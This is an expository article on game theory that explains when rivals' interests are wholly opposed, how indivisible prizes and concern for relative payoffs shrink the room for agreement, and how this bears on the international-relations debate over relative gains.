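# Harming rivals for relative power, and how indivisible payoffs can leave agents nothing to gain from cooperation

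## Payoffs, power and gains from cooperation

Agents sometimes accept a loss in order to inflict a larger or more lasting one on a rival. A firm may sell below cost until a competitor runs out of money, and a state may go to war with a neighbour that it expects to be stronger in ten years. Economists study such conduct in the theory of contests, political scientists in the theory of war, and computer scientists in experiments with artificial agents that learn by playing against one another. All three use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theory is also used to study whether rivals who harm each other could have reached an agreement that suited both of them better. This depends largely on whether they can divide what they are contesting. Two states can split a province, for example, which is not an option for two claimants to a throne.

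### Agents, strategies and payoffs

An agent in game theory is anything that has preferences and acts on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* counts people, bears, bees, firms and countries as possible agents, since an agent doesn't need to deliberate consciously. Agents are in a game when at least one of them can get what it wants only by anticipating what the others will do. A strategy specifies what an agent will do in every position the others' choices might put it in. The agents' strategies together produce an outcome, and each agent's payoff is a number representing how much it likes that outcome.

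In the encyclopedia's main example, a fugitive has to cross a river by one of three bridges, and a hunter with a gun waits at one of them, out of his sight. The fugitive gets a payoff of 1 if he escapes and 0 if he dies; the hunter gets the reverse. Suppose the bridges are equally safe. If good reasoning led the fugitive to a particular bridge, the hunter could repeat the reasoning and wait there, so the fugitive does best to choose at random, with a one-third chance for each. The hunter does the same, so the fugitive escapes two times in three. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither agent could raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

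Now suppose that falling rocks kill one in ten of those who cross the second bridge, and cobras kill two in ten of those who cross the third. In the new equilibrium, the hunter waits at the safe bridge with probability 49/121, at the rocky one with probability 41/121 and at the cobra bridge with probability 31/121. The fugitive uses them with probabilities 36/121, 40/121 and 45/121, so he crosses most often where the crossing is most dangerous. He does this because the hunter, by waiting at a bridge, prevents only the escapes that would have succeeded there. The probability of such an escape is the probability that he uses the bridge times the probability that he survives the crossing. If this product were larger at one bridge than at the others, she would always wait there, so he keeps it equal to 36/121 at all three. He escapes in about 60% of cases.

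Each bridge offers him a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between lotteries. We can know that the fugitive prefers escape to a bullet, and a bullet to a snakebite, without knowing how much extra risk of snakebite he would accept for a better chance of escape. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave game theory its first general form in the 1940s, solved this by measuring the strength of a preference by the risks an agent will take. In their method, the agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. The value of a lottery is its expected utility, which is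 the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If an agent is indifferent between half a province and a coin toss between all of it and none of it, the half has a utility of 0.5. A more cautious agent that would want a 70% chance of the whole before giving up its half has a utility of 0.7 for the same land.

The method sets each agent's utility scale separately, from that agent's own best and worst outcomes, so one agent's utility of 0.7 can't be compared with another's. This limits its use in studying rivalry, because subtracting B's payoff from A's requires a common unit, such as money, land or points in a match.

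### When both could do better

The best-known game of all, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has an equilibrium that both agents dislike. The police hold two robbers and offer each the same terms. If one confesses and the other refuses, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess they serve five years each, and if both refuse they serve two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the outcomes these payoffs, with the first prisoner's number first:

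| | Second refuses | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First confesses** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other stays silent, 2 instead of 0 if the other confesses). Both therefore confess, which is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would be better off moving from 2, 2 to 3, 3. A change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off is called a Pareto improvement. Here, "gain from cooperation" means an available Pareto improvement.

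Even when a Pareto improvement exists, agents may not be able to trust each other to carry it out. If the prisoners promise each other to refuse, each has a reason to break the promise, so talking beforehand doesn't help. Agents don't face this problem in a different game, Hi-lo. Two agents each pick one of two options. They get 10 each if both pick the first, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if their picks differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but agents at 1, 1 could move to 10, 10 simply by agreeing to, since neither could gain by breaking the agreement.

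### Common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on cooperation among people and machines, sorts games by how far the agents' payoffs move together. In a game of pure common interest, such as Hi-lo, an increase in one agent's payoff always comes with an increase in the others'. In a game of pure conflicting interest, such as the one between the fugitive and the hunter, an increase for one agent always comes with a decrease for the others. All other games have mixed motives, meaning that the agents' interests agree over some outcomes and conflict over others. Examples include the Prisoner's Dilemma and two cases from the teaching material in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*: families who fish from one lake, and friends who want to meet in town but prefer slightly different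 places. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) adds the example of a footballer who wants the team to win and also wants to score the goals.

Cooperation is impossible only under pure conflict, where no change of outcome would benefit both sides. One shared preference is enough to give a game mixed motives, even between deadly enemies. Suppose the hunter would rather shoot the fugitive, and take the credit, than have a cobra kill him. Suppose the fugitive would also rather be shot than die of snakebite, so both would welcome a change from snakebite to gunshot.

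Dafoe and colleagues think that pure conflict is rare. They first consider games in which two agents have two options each, distinguished only by how each agent ranks the four possible outcomes. There are 144 distinct games of this kind, and in the overwhelming majority the agents have some interest in common. Adding a third agent also usually ends pure conflict, because two of the three can then gain by working together, even if only against the third. Even between two agents, a common interest may arise if one can benefit the other at some loss to itself, unless their utilities are perfectly opposed to begin with.

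The count is weaker evidence than it looks because it gives every ranking the same weight, while actual rivals' preferences are not random. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is also relatively rare in the real world, but they don't measure it. When two agents find common ground by ganging up on a third, they gain from cooperating, but the third is worse off.

Research on artificial agents has nonetheless leaned towards pure conflict, and its best-known successes include chess, Go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers with a rough keyword search and found that about 10–15% of machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers. They suggest that researchers may favour two-player games of pure conflict for convenience, since a computer can find the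 equilibrium efficiently and the equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which describes a set of test environments for learning agents, reports that mixed-motive games, where cooperation and competition can have any relative weight, still receive less systematic coverage than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones.

Other writers draw the same three-way division with slightly different tests. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) classifies settings by their rewards, which are identical for all agents in cooperative settings, often add up to zero in adversarial ones, and are neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed in mixed-motive ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies them by whether the agents' objectives are the same,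 overlapping or completely opposed. It defines conflict more broadly than in everyday use, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that leaves room for a Pareto improvement, so an overfished lake counts as conflict just as a war does. The exact test for pure competition has to hold for lotteries over outcomes as well as for outcomes that are certain.

Hammond and colleagues warn against assuming that two agents share an objective because they want the same prize. If only one can win it, their wishes are symmetric but opposed, since each one's success is the other's failure. Teammates who win a prize together or not at all do share an objective.

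### A contested prize

Let two agents, A and B, contest a prize worth 1 to whichever of them holds it. If they fight, A wins with probability p = 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the fighting destroys a fraction d = 0.2 of the prize, so that the winner holds 0.8 and the loser nothing. Both agents are indifferent to risk: a 60% chance of the prize is worth 0.6 to them. The expected payoffs from fighting are then

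A: p(1 − d) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

B: (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Together they expect 0.8, and the fight has destroyed the other 0.2.

If the prize is divisible, like land or money, they can share it in any proportion. A split of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B matches their chances of winning and leaves A 0.12 better off than fighting and B 0.08 better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, similarly showed that under very broad conditions there is a peaceful bargain that both states would prefer to war, because war is costly and its result uncertain. Many scholars had held that rational leaders go to war when no such bargain exists.

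MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Fearon's argument describe the two states as engaged in zero-sum bargaining over territory. This is correct if we compare only ways of dividing the territory, since every acre one state gains is an acre the other loses. But when the states can also fight, the game has mixed motives, because both prefer some divisions to fighting. Rivals who consider only the division may well mistake their whole relationship for pure conflict.

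An indivisible prize, such as a throne, must go entirely to one agent. If A and B settle peacefully, one gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 0. The agent left with nothing would rather fight, so simply awarding the prize to one of them will not satisfy both. The slides list indivisible goods as one of three causes of war between rational states, along with uncertainty about the costs of war and shifts in power. Fearon himself counted essentially two mechanisms, so the importance of indivisibility is open to argument.

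### Absolute payoff, relative payoff and power

"Payoff" has so far meant utility, which covers everything an agent cares about and need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, one raising money for the children of Calcutta and the other for those of Bogotá, who face a Prisoner's Dilemma because of an aid agency's rules. Likewise, if an agent cares how well it does compared with its rival, its utility already includes that concern. It helps to separate this concern out by distinguishing absolute from relative payoffs. An agent's absolute payoff is what it receives, regardless of what others receive. Its relative payoff is its own payoff minus a weight λ times the rival's, or times the average of the rivals' payoffs if there are several. At λ = 0 the agent ignores its rival's payoff, and at λ = 1 it cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

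The two aims can lead to opposite actions. Suppose that sabotaging B would lower A's payoff by 0.02 and B's by 0.05. If A cares only about its absolute payoff, it should leave B alone. With λ = 1, A gains 0.03 from the sabotage and should go ahead. Wanting to come out ahead also differs from disliking inequality, which some models of human behaviour include in the players' payoffs. A person who dislikes inequality may make a sacrifice to help a rival who has fallen behind.

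Power is an agent's ability to get the outcomes it wants despite opposition. In the contest between A and B, it is the probability of winning. A may want B weaker even if it cares nothing for power in itself or for B's misfortune. If the sabotage raised A's chance of winning a later fight from 0.6 to 0.7, that fight would be worth 0.56 to A instead of 0.48. Ignoring any discount for delay, this gain of 0.08 is well above the 0.02 that A loses by carrying out the sabotage. An agent with λ = 1 also has a use for power, because a stronger position helps it widen the margin.

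An observer who saw only the sabotage could not tell which aim motivated it until no later contest remained. At that point, an agent that wanted power to increase its absolute payoff would have no reason to continue the sabotage, while one that cared about the margin would continue as long as the harm, weighted by λ, exceeded the payoff it gave up to cause it.

Why would A or B accept a loss to hurt the other when the harm brings no immediate benefit? And when would they have nothing to gain from an agreement, even though a fight would destroy a fifth of what they both want?

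## When two agents' interests are wholly opposed

A two-agent game of pure conflict is called purely competitive, though game theorists more often call it strictly competitive, as Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa did in 1957.

To define it exactly, let s and t be any two pairs of strategies, with one strategy for each agent in each pair, and let u_A and u_B be the agents' expected utilities. The game is purely competitive if, for every s and t,

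u_A(s) ≥ u_A(t) if and only if u_B(s) ≤ u_B(t).

The strategies include mixed ones, in which an agent picks among its actions at random, as the fugitive does among the bridges. A move from s to t must therefore either leave both expected payoffs unchanged or raise one and lower the other. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) describe every pair of mixed strategies as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other pair makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. So the agents have nothing to gain from cooperation, whether or not they are at an equilibrium.

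### Why opposed rankings are not enough

Some writers compare only pure strategies, which involve no randomness. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, define strictly competitive games this way. The looser definition admits games in which both agents could gain from an agreement. Here is one, with A's payoff first:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
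|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | 0, 10 | 8, 8 |
| **A plays bottom** | 8, 8 | 10, 0 |

The agents rank the outcomes in exactly opposite orders, so no cell is better than another for both. But if each agent chooses by tossing a coin, each cell is equally likely. Each agent's expected payoff is then (0 + 8 + 8 + 10)/4 = 6.5, so both would prefer a certain payoff of 8.

In this game the agents would reach 8, 8 without any agreement, because bottom is always better for A and left is always better for B. The same three pairs of payoffs can also produce a game in which they would not:

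| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays top** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **A plays bottom** | 0, 10 | 8, 8 |

In the only equilibrium, A plays top one time in six and B plays left four times in nine, which gives A about 4.4 and B about 8.3. Both would do better, getting 4.8 and 8.8, if they agreed that A would always play bottom and B would play right 60% of the time. But they face a commitment problem, because once A is sure to play bottom, B does best by breaking the agreement and always playing left.

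Each outcome can be plotted as a point, with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. A lottery between two outcomes lies on the straight line joining them. The point (8, 8) lies above the line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), so the agents lose by mixing the extremes. If the middle outcome were (2, 2), it would lie below the line, and in the first table both agents would do better by tossing coins, for 3.5 each, than by settling on the middle. The forum post *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* concludes that once agents can randomise, their interests are completely opposed only if all the outcomes lie on one straight, downward-sloping line.

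In the contest between A and B, every division of the prize gives payoffs on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The payoffs from fighting, (0.48, 0.32), lie below that line. If fighting destroyed nothing, it would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, also on the line, and the contest would be purely competitive.

Whether two agents' interests are wholly opposed can therefore depend on which outcomes we count. *EPTAS for stable allocations in matching games* (Garrido-Lucero and Laraki, 2021) gives an example in which a man and a woman each get one unit by staying single. If they marry, he gets ten units minus whatever he pays her, and she gets the payment. Their payoffs within the marriage always add up to ten, so their interests are wholly opposed if we leave out the option of staying single. But both prefer marrying to staying single at any payment between one unit and nine. If he can't bind himself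 to pay, she expects nothing from the marriage and stays single, which leaves each of them with one unit.

### The falling line

Adler and colleagues proved that the straight line is necessary in every two-player game with finitely many actions. If the game is purely competitive, there are a positive number m and a constant c such that, in every cell of the payoff table,

u_B = c − m × u_A.

The converse is easy to check, since multiplying by a negative number reverses every comparison between expected payoffs.

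Rescaling the payoffs therefore turns any purely competitive game into a zero-sum one. This doesn't alter the agents' situation, because the unit and zero point of a utility scale are arbitrary. The forum post illustrates this with matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Alice wins if they match. If a win is worth 100 to Alice and 1 to Bob, their payoffs add up to 100 when the coins match and 1 when they don't, but neither has a reason to play differently than if both wins were worth 1. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) shows more generally that an agent's best responses stay the same when we multiply its utilities by a positive number and add a constant, even if the constant depends on what the other agents do. No other transformation applied to each payoff separately preserves best responses in every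 game.

A fixed total of money or land, however, does not make a game purely competitive. Two cautious agents might each assign a utility of 0.7 to half a province, 1 to the whole and 0 to nothing. Splitting the province gives each agent 0.7, while a coin toss for the whole gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so they have a common interest in avoiding the toss. A and B lack this common interest only because they are indifferent to risk.

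Robert Aumann stated the theorem in a survey of game theory in 1987, and textbooks repeated it, but Adler and colleagues knew of no proof. Others had pointed to an easier result, which assumes that the agents have opposite preferences over every lottery. Agents who choose independently can't produce every lottery. In the tables above, for example, they can't land in the top-left cell half the time and the bottom-right cell the other half, because independent choices would sometimes land them in the other two cells. The theorem assumes opposite preferences only over the lotteries that independent choices can produce.

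One of the two proofs in the 2009 paper works by contradiction:

1. Replace B's payoffs with B's losses, which are the same numbers with the sign reversed. A's best cell must also be the cell where B loses most. Otherwise, moving from B's worst cell to A's best one would help B without hurting A. Likewise, A's worst cell must be where B loses least.
2. Rescale A's payoff and B's loss so that both run from 0 to 1. They now agree in every cell where either of them is 0 or 1.
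3. Suppose they disagree somewhere else, and take the cell with the largest gap. Say A's payoff there is 0.4 and B's loss is 0.5.
4. Let the agents gradually shift their probabilities from a cell worth 0 to a cell worth 1. A's expected payoff passes continuously from 0 to 1, so some mixture gives A exactly 0.4. A is indifferent between this mixture and the disputed cell, so B must be indifferent too, and B's expected loss in the mixture is 0.5.
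5. The gap in the mixture is therefore 0.1. But it is also an average of the gaps in the cells that the mixture uses. None of these exceeds 0.1, and the cell worth 1 has no gap at all, so the average must be smaller than 0.1. This contradiction means that no cell can have a gap.

The other proof is algebraic. It treats a difference in expected payoffs as a polynomial in the agents' probabilities and shows that two such polynomials always have the same sign only if one is a positive multiple of the other.

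*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extended the theorem beyond finite tables. It assumes that each agent can blend any two of its strategies in any proportion (its strategy set is convex), and that each payoff changes linearly as an agent blends its strategies. The result therefore covers agents who randomise over a continuous range of actions, such as prices. Raimondo had already proved this case in 2023 for actions on an interval.

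One of Khan and colleagues' proofs builds on the finite case. Any three pairs of strategies involve at most three strategies for each agent, so they belong to a finite game, and the 2009 theorem implies that their three payoff points lie on a downward-sloping line. If we fix two pairs with different payoffs, the payoff point of every other pair must lie on the line through their two points. Khan and colleagues also correct a step in Aumann's statement, which assumes that agents with opposed preferences over outcomes also have opposed preferences over random mixtures of those outcomes. They note that this does not always follow.

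### Minimax play, promises and threats

In a purely competitive game, B can raise its own payoff only by lowering A's, so A can reasonably plan for the worst. A security strategy makes A's worst possible payoff as high as it can be, and that payoff is A's security level. By the minimax theorem, which Apt and Simon state for strictly competitive games, an agent's equilibrium strategy is also a security strategy, and its equilibrium payoff is its security level. If the fugitive who faces rocks and cobras plays his equilibrium strategy, he escapes with probability 72/121 whichever bridge the hunter watches, so he would be no worse off if he told her in advance how likely he was to choose each bridge.

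If there are several equilibria, they all give the same payoffs, and the agents needn't agree on which one to play. If A uses its strategy from one equilibrium and B uses its strategy from another, they still get those payoffs. In Hi-lo, agents who did this would get nothing.

Promises are useless here because exchanging them moves the agents from one pair of strategies to another, and no such move benefits both. Threats also fail. A can get more than its equilibrium payoff only if B gets less than its own, and B can prevent that by playing its security strategy, whatever A threatens.

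A mediator might instead pick a pair of actions at random and privately tell each agent its part. In some games this gives the agents more in total than any Nash equilibrium does. *Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) measures the value of such help with three ratios. The first compares an agent's lowest equilibrium payoff with its security level. The second compares the agents' best total under a mediator with their best total in equilibrium, and the third compares the highest total anyone could impose with the best total under a mediator. When two agents compete only over who ranks first, all three ratios equal 1, so the agents gain nothing from a mediator or even from someone who could dictate their actions.

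Threats become useful when there is something to gain from an agreement. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* describes John Nash's model of bargaining, in which the agents first commit to what they will do if talks fail and then make their demands. If the agents play rationally, their demands lead to an outcome that leaves nothing more to gain from cooperation. The threats therefore affect only how the agents share the benefits of agreeing, which makes the choice of threats as adversarial as a zero-sum game.

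Planning for the worst can also be the right strategy when interests are not wholly opposed. In 1961 Aumann defined a wider class, the almost strictly competitive games. Brandt and colleagues describe these as two-player games whose Nash equilibria are also "twisted" equilibria, in which neither agent can lower the other's payoff by changing its own strategy. The Prisoner's Dilemma is an example, because by confessing, each prisoner does the best he can for himself and the worst he can to the other. Each has a security level of 2 and gets 2 in equilibrium, though each would get 3 if they agreed not to confess and kept to it.

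Strategically zero-sum games are a related class, in which each game has the same best responses as some zero-sum game. According to *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2022), these are exactly the two-player games in which a mediator can't improve on a fully mixed equilibrium, one where each agent uses all its actions. The class includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, where confessing is each prisoner's only best response whatever the other does. The same is true of a zero-sum game in which a prisoner who confesses alone gains 1 and the other loses 1, while both get 0 if they make the same choice. So a game can match a zero-sum game in every best response and still let both agents gain from an enforceable contract, which is impossible in a purely competitive game.

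### Three or more agents

Three agents can't all be wholly opposed to one another. If whatever is better for A is worse for B, and whatever is worse for B is better for C, then A and C want the same things. Dafoe and colleagues note that a larger game can consist of separate two-agent contests, each pure conflict. This holds only while no agent can intervene in the others' contests, since an agent that could would share an interest with one side.

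Suppose A, B and C divide a prize worth 1 by majority vote. Their payoffs always add up to 1, so any change that helps one hurts another. The three together therefore gain nothing from cooperation, but two of them can gain by cooperating against the third. From an equal division, A and B can vote themselves half each, which gives each an extra sixth and leaves C with nothing. C can then offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which both prefer. No division is stable, because the other two can always outvote an agent that holds a share and split that share between them. If the prize is indivisible and each agent starts with a one-third chance, A and B can raise their chances to a half by promising to toss a coin and both vote for the winner, so promises are valuable even though the total payoff is constant.

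Any game becomes constant-sum if we add a player who has only one action and whose payoff offsets the others' gains and losses. Brandt and colleagues credit this observation to von Neumann and Morgenstern. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs, we could add a bystander who receives 6 minus the prisoners' total. The three payoffs would then add up to 6 in every cell, but the prisoners would have the same reasons to cooperate as before.

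Minimax play is also less reliable with more than two agents. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, studies networks in which each agent plays two-player games with its neighbours and all the agents' payoffs add up to zero. A computer can still find an equilibrium efficiently. But an agent's payoff may differ between equilibria, and if agents choose strategies from different equilibria, the result may not be an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy also need not maximise an agent's worst-case payoff.

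Brandt and colleagues examine ranking games, in which each outcome puts the players in order and each player cares only about their own rank. Coming first is worth 1 to a player and coming last is worth 0. The values of the ranks in between never rise as the rank gets worse, but they can differ between players, who may disagree about whether a guaranteed second place is better than an even chance of first or third. With two players the game is constant-sum, because one always gets 1 and the other 0.

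In a race with three players, their interests need not be wholly opposed. Suppose A and B care only about winning, while C wants only to avoid coming last. If they finish in the order A, B, C, they get 1, 0 and 0. If B and C swap places, C gets 1 and the others' payoffs don't change. This is a Pareto improvement in a race where nobody cares about anyone else's result. Brandt and colleagues show that no rescaling of the payoffs makes this game constant-sum.

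Another of their examples is a single-winner game, in which only first place has any value. Alice, Bob and Charlie simultaneously decide whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if it is zero. Alice can guarantee herself a 50% chance of winning by tossing a coin to decide, while Bob and Charlie can't guarantee themselves any chance. In one equilibrium, Bob always raises his hand and the others toss coins, so Alice and Bob each win half the time and Charlie never wins.

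Charlie's choice can't help him in this equilibrium, but it matters a great deal to Alice. If he told her his choice beforehand, she could always make the number of hands odd and win. He would lose nothing by telling her, but Bob would never win. When only two agents compete, neither can benefit from helping the other in this way.

Brandt and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium in a three-player ranking game is at least as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game. For most kinds of ranking game, the proof converts the two-player game's payoffs to 0s and 1s and embeds it in a three-player ranking game. The third player wins whenever both original players would get 0. The original players therefore share an interest in keeping the third from winning, and a three-player ranking game can include the same mix of shared and opposed interests as any two-player game.

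### How often are interests wholly opposed?

Of the 144 two-by-two games that Dafoe and colleagues consider, six are games of pure conflict. An agent can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, leaving out ties, and only one of B's 24 possible rankings is the exact reverse of A's, so one game in 24 is pure conflict. Another six are games of pure common interest, in which the two agents' rankings are identical.

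These shares depend on how many outcomes we distinguish. If each agent has three actions, the game has nine outcomes, and only one pair of rankings in 362,880 is exactly opposed. If we distinguish only two outcomes, such as victory for A and victory for B, half of all pairs are opposed. Someone who describes wars only by who wins will therefore classify far more of them as pure conflict than someone who also records how long the same wars last and what they destroy.

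By the theorem, pure conflict is rarer still, because it requires payoffs that lie exactly on a line, not just opposed rankings. If we drew the payoffs of a two-by-two game at random from a continuous range, the probability of this would be zero, as would the probability of pure common interest. But people deliberately create both kinds of situation, as when they play chess or form teams whose members win or lose together. We can therefore learn little from counting possible games about how often agents face each kind.

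It also leaves out how much the agents could gain. Suppose two rivals can get 5 each from a coin toss or 5.1 each from an agreement. Their game is not purely competitive, but they may reasonably decide not to negotiate if negotiating would reduce each one's payoff by 0.2. In practice, it is often more useful to ask how far the outcomes lie from the line than whether they lie exactly on it.

Dafoe and colleagues' point about costly helpful acts does not depend on counting. Suppose a game has two outcomes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the winner can now give up 1 to give the loser 3. This adds the outcomes (9, 3) and (3, 9). If the agents are equally likely to win, each expects 5 without the helpful act and 6 if they agree in advance that the winner will help. They now have a common interest in making that agreement, though the winner will be tempted to break it.

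The act has this effect because it trades A's payoff for B's at a different rate from the rest of the game. Giving up 1 to provide the other agent with 1 would only move them along the line. An act that took 3 from the winner and gave the loser 1 would also end pure conflict, because the agents would then share an interest in avoiding it. So would a fight that destroys part of the prize.

How often rivals can help each other at such a rate is an empirical question. Two chess players can't help each other on the board, where one player's win is the other's loss, but they can agree beforehand to share the prize money. Rivals may be closer to pure conflict than a random pair of agents, since they may have already made whatever agreements they could. Their remaining interests are more likely to be opposed if they care about their margin over each other, or if what they are contesting can only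 be won or lost.

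## How caring about relative payoffs shrinks the room for agreement

Suppose that A and B each value their own payoff minus λ times the other's, and that a deal would raise A's payoff by g_A and B's by g_B. The deal changes A's utility by g_A − λg_B and B's by g_B − λg_A. Both accept only if neither change is negative, which requires

λ ≤ g_A/g_B ≤ 1/λ.

At λ = 0, any two positive gains meet this condition. At λ = 1/2, neither agent can gain more than twice as much as the other. A deal with gains of 6 and 4 benefits both agents only while λ is below 2/3. Above that, the agent who would gain 4 prefers no deal, because λ times the other's gain of 6 is more than its own gain of 4.

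Put another way, each agent insists on at least λ/(1 + λ) of the total gain. In the contest over a prize worth 1, the total gain from peace is the 0.2 that a fight would destroy, and the range of acceptable splits narrows as λ rises:

| λ | Smallest share of the prize A accepts | Largest share B lets A have |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.613 |
| 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

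The split of 0.6 to 0.4 leaves A 0.12 and B 0.08 better off than fighting. Like its share, B's gain is two-thirds of A's, so once λ passes 2/3, B prefers to fight, even though it would probably lose.

The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that dividing a good is zero-sum, as the lecture slides on Fearon do, and concludes that all gains are relative. But caring about the margin changes how A compares a division with an outcome that has a different total, such as a fight. It doesn't change how A ranks the possible divisions, because A's utility from a share x is x − λ(1 − x), which rises with x whatever λ is.

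The two agents' utilities add up to (1 − λ) times the sum of their payoffs, so at λ = 1 every game between them is zero-sum. In Hi-lo, for example, the agents no longer have a reason to prefer 10 each to 1 each, because neither outcome puts anyone ahead. Above λ = 1 they again have a common interest, but in lower payoffs, so both would rather have nothing than 5 each.

A weight below 1 can also make two agents' interests wholly opposed if they have few options. If the deal with gains of 6 and 4 is the only alternative to no deal, any λ above 2/3 makes their interests opposed. But if the payoffs of three or more outcomes don't lie on one line, only λ = 1 will put them on one. At any lower weight, some change of outcome or lottery would still benefit both agents.

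Now suppose a deal creates a gain of 10 that only one agent can have, and costs the other nothing. In absolute payoffs, this is a Pareto improvement. But the agent who goes without loses 10λ in utility, so it refuses at any λ above 0. If the agents could share the 10 equally, or toss a coin for it, each would have an expected payoff of 5 and an expected utility gain of 5(1 − λ), which is positive for any λ below 1. A lottery therefore restores the agreement that indivisibility prevented, provided the loser accepts the result.

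### More than two agents

With n agents, let each value its own payoff minus λ times the average of the others'. One rival's gain raises that average by only 1/(n − 1) as much. When a deal affects only A and B, they therefore treat it as two isolated agents with a weight of λ/(n − 1) would. If each gains g, each one's utility rises by

g × (1 − λ/(n − 1)).

At λ = 1, this is zero if A and B are alone, g/2 if there is one bystander and 0.9g if there are nine. Both agents move ahead of the average when n exceeds 2. In the contest over the prize, two bystanders widen the range at λ = 1 from the single point 0.58 to the interval between 0.53 and 0.63, so the 0.6 to 0.4 split is acceptable again.

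Each bystander loses 2λg/(n − 1) in utility, and at λ = 1 all n utilities still add up to zero. As in the division by majority vote, the whole group has nothing to gain from cooperation, but two of its members can gain by making the rest worse off.

Bystanders also weaken the motive for harming a rival. If A pays c to inflict a loss of h on B, A's utility changes by λh/(n − 1) − c, so the harm is worthwhile only if

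h/c > (n − 1)/λ.

In the sabotage described earlier, A lost 0.02 and B lost 0.05, which is 2.5 times as much. At λ = 1, A would carry it out if there were no bystanders or only one, but not if there were two. With one bystander, C, A's utility rises by only 0.005, while C's rises by 0.035 without any effort because both its rivals lose. A and C would therefore each prefer the other to do the sabotage.

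This dilution depends on A harming one rival at a time and comparing itself with everyone equally. An action that lowers every rival's payoff by h raises A's utility by λh − c, however many rivals there are. If half of A's concern about relative payoffs is with B, A weighs B's gains at λ/2 even among a hundred agents.

### The dispute over relative gains

Political scientists have argued about how much concern for relative payoffs limits cooperation between states. Liberal institutionalists held that international institutions can help states reach agreements that benefit all of them. Joseph Grieco, a realist, replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, makes states unwilling to cooperate. Realists argue that a state may reject an agreement that would benefit it because it fears its partner will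 gain more.

*Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay on early experiments, uses the Agreed Framework of 1994 as an example. North Korea agreed to freeze its main plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil, two reactors and steps towards normal relations with the United States. Both sides stood to gain, but the agreement broke down, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, citing its security. This is weak evidence that relative advantage mattered for its own sake. A government that wanted only to survive might also have refused to depend on its adversaries, which fits Robert Powell's 1991 account, in which states seek relative gains as a means to later absolute gains.

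Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states and help to justify treating international anarchy as a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier for that game, a prisoner gains 1 + 3λ by confessing if the other stays silent, and each gains 1 − λ if both switch from confession to silence. As λ rises from 0 to 1/2, the gain from confessing rises from 1 to 2.5, and the gain from mutual silence falls from 1 to 0.5.

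Snidal's main claim was that seeking relative gains matters much less when the states' absolute payoffs do not already form a Prisoner's Dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. He concluded that relative gains could not sustain the realist critique, though they might affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

The three scholars debated the matter in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist arguments. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other important reasons states care about relative gains. Snidal responded with another proof that the effect diminishes as the number of states grows, this time without the assumptions that worried Grieco. Powell discussed the merits of different assumptions about what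 states want and what constrains them.

The λ model supports Snidal's point about the number of states if states weigh all their rivals equally and outsiders get nothing from the deal. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a summary of an EU research project, describes his model as one in which two cooperating states face others outside the agreement. If two states instead pay to clean up a sea that all n states use, every state benefits but only those two bear the cost. At λ = 1, the two fall behind however large the benefit is, and adding more states doesn't help them.

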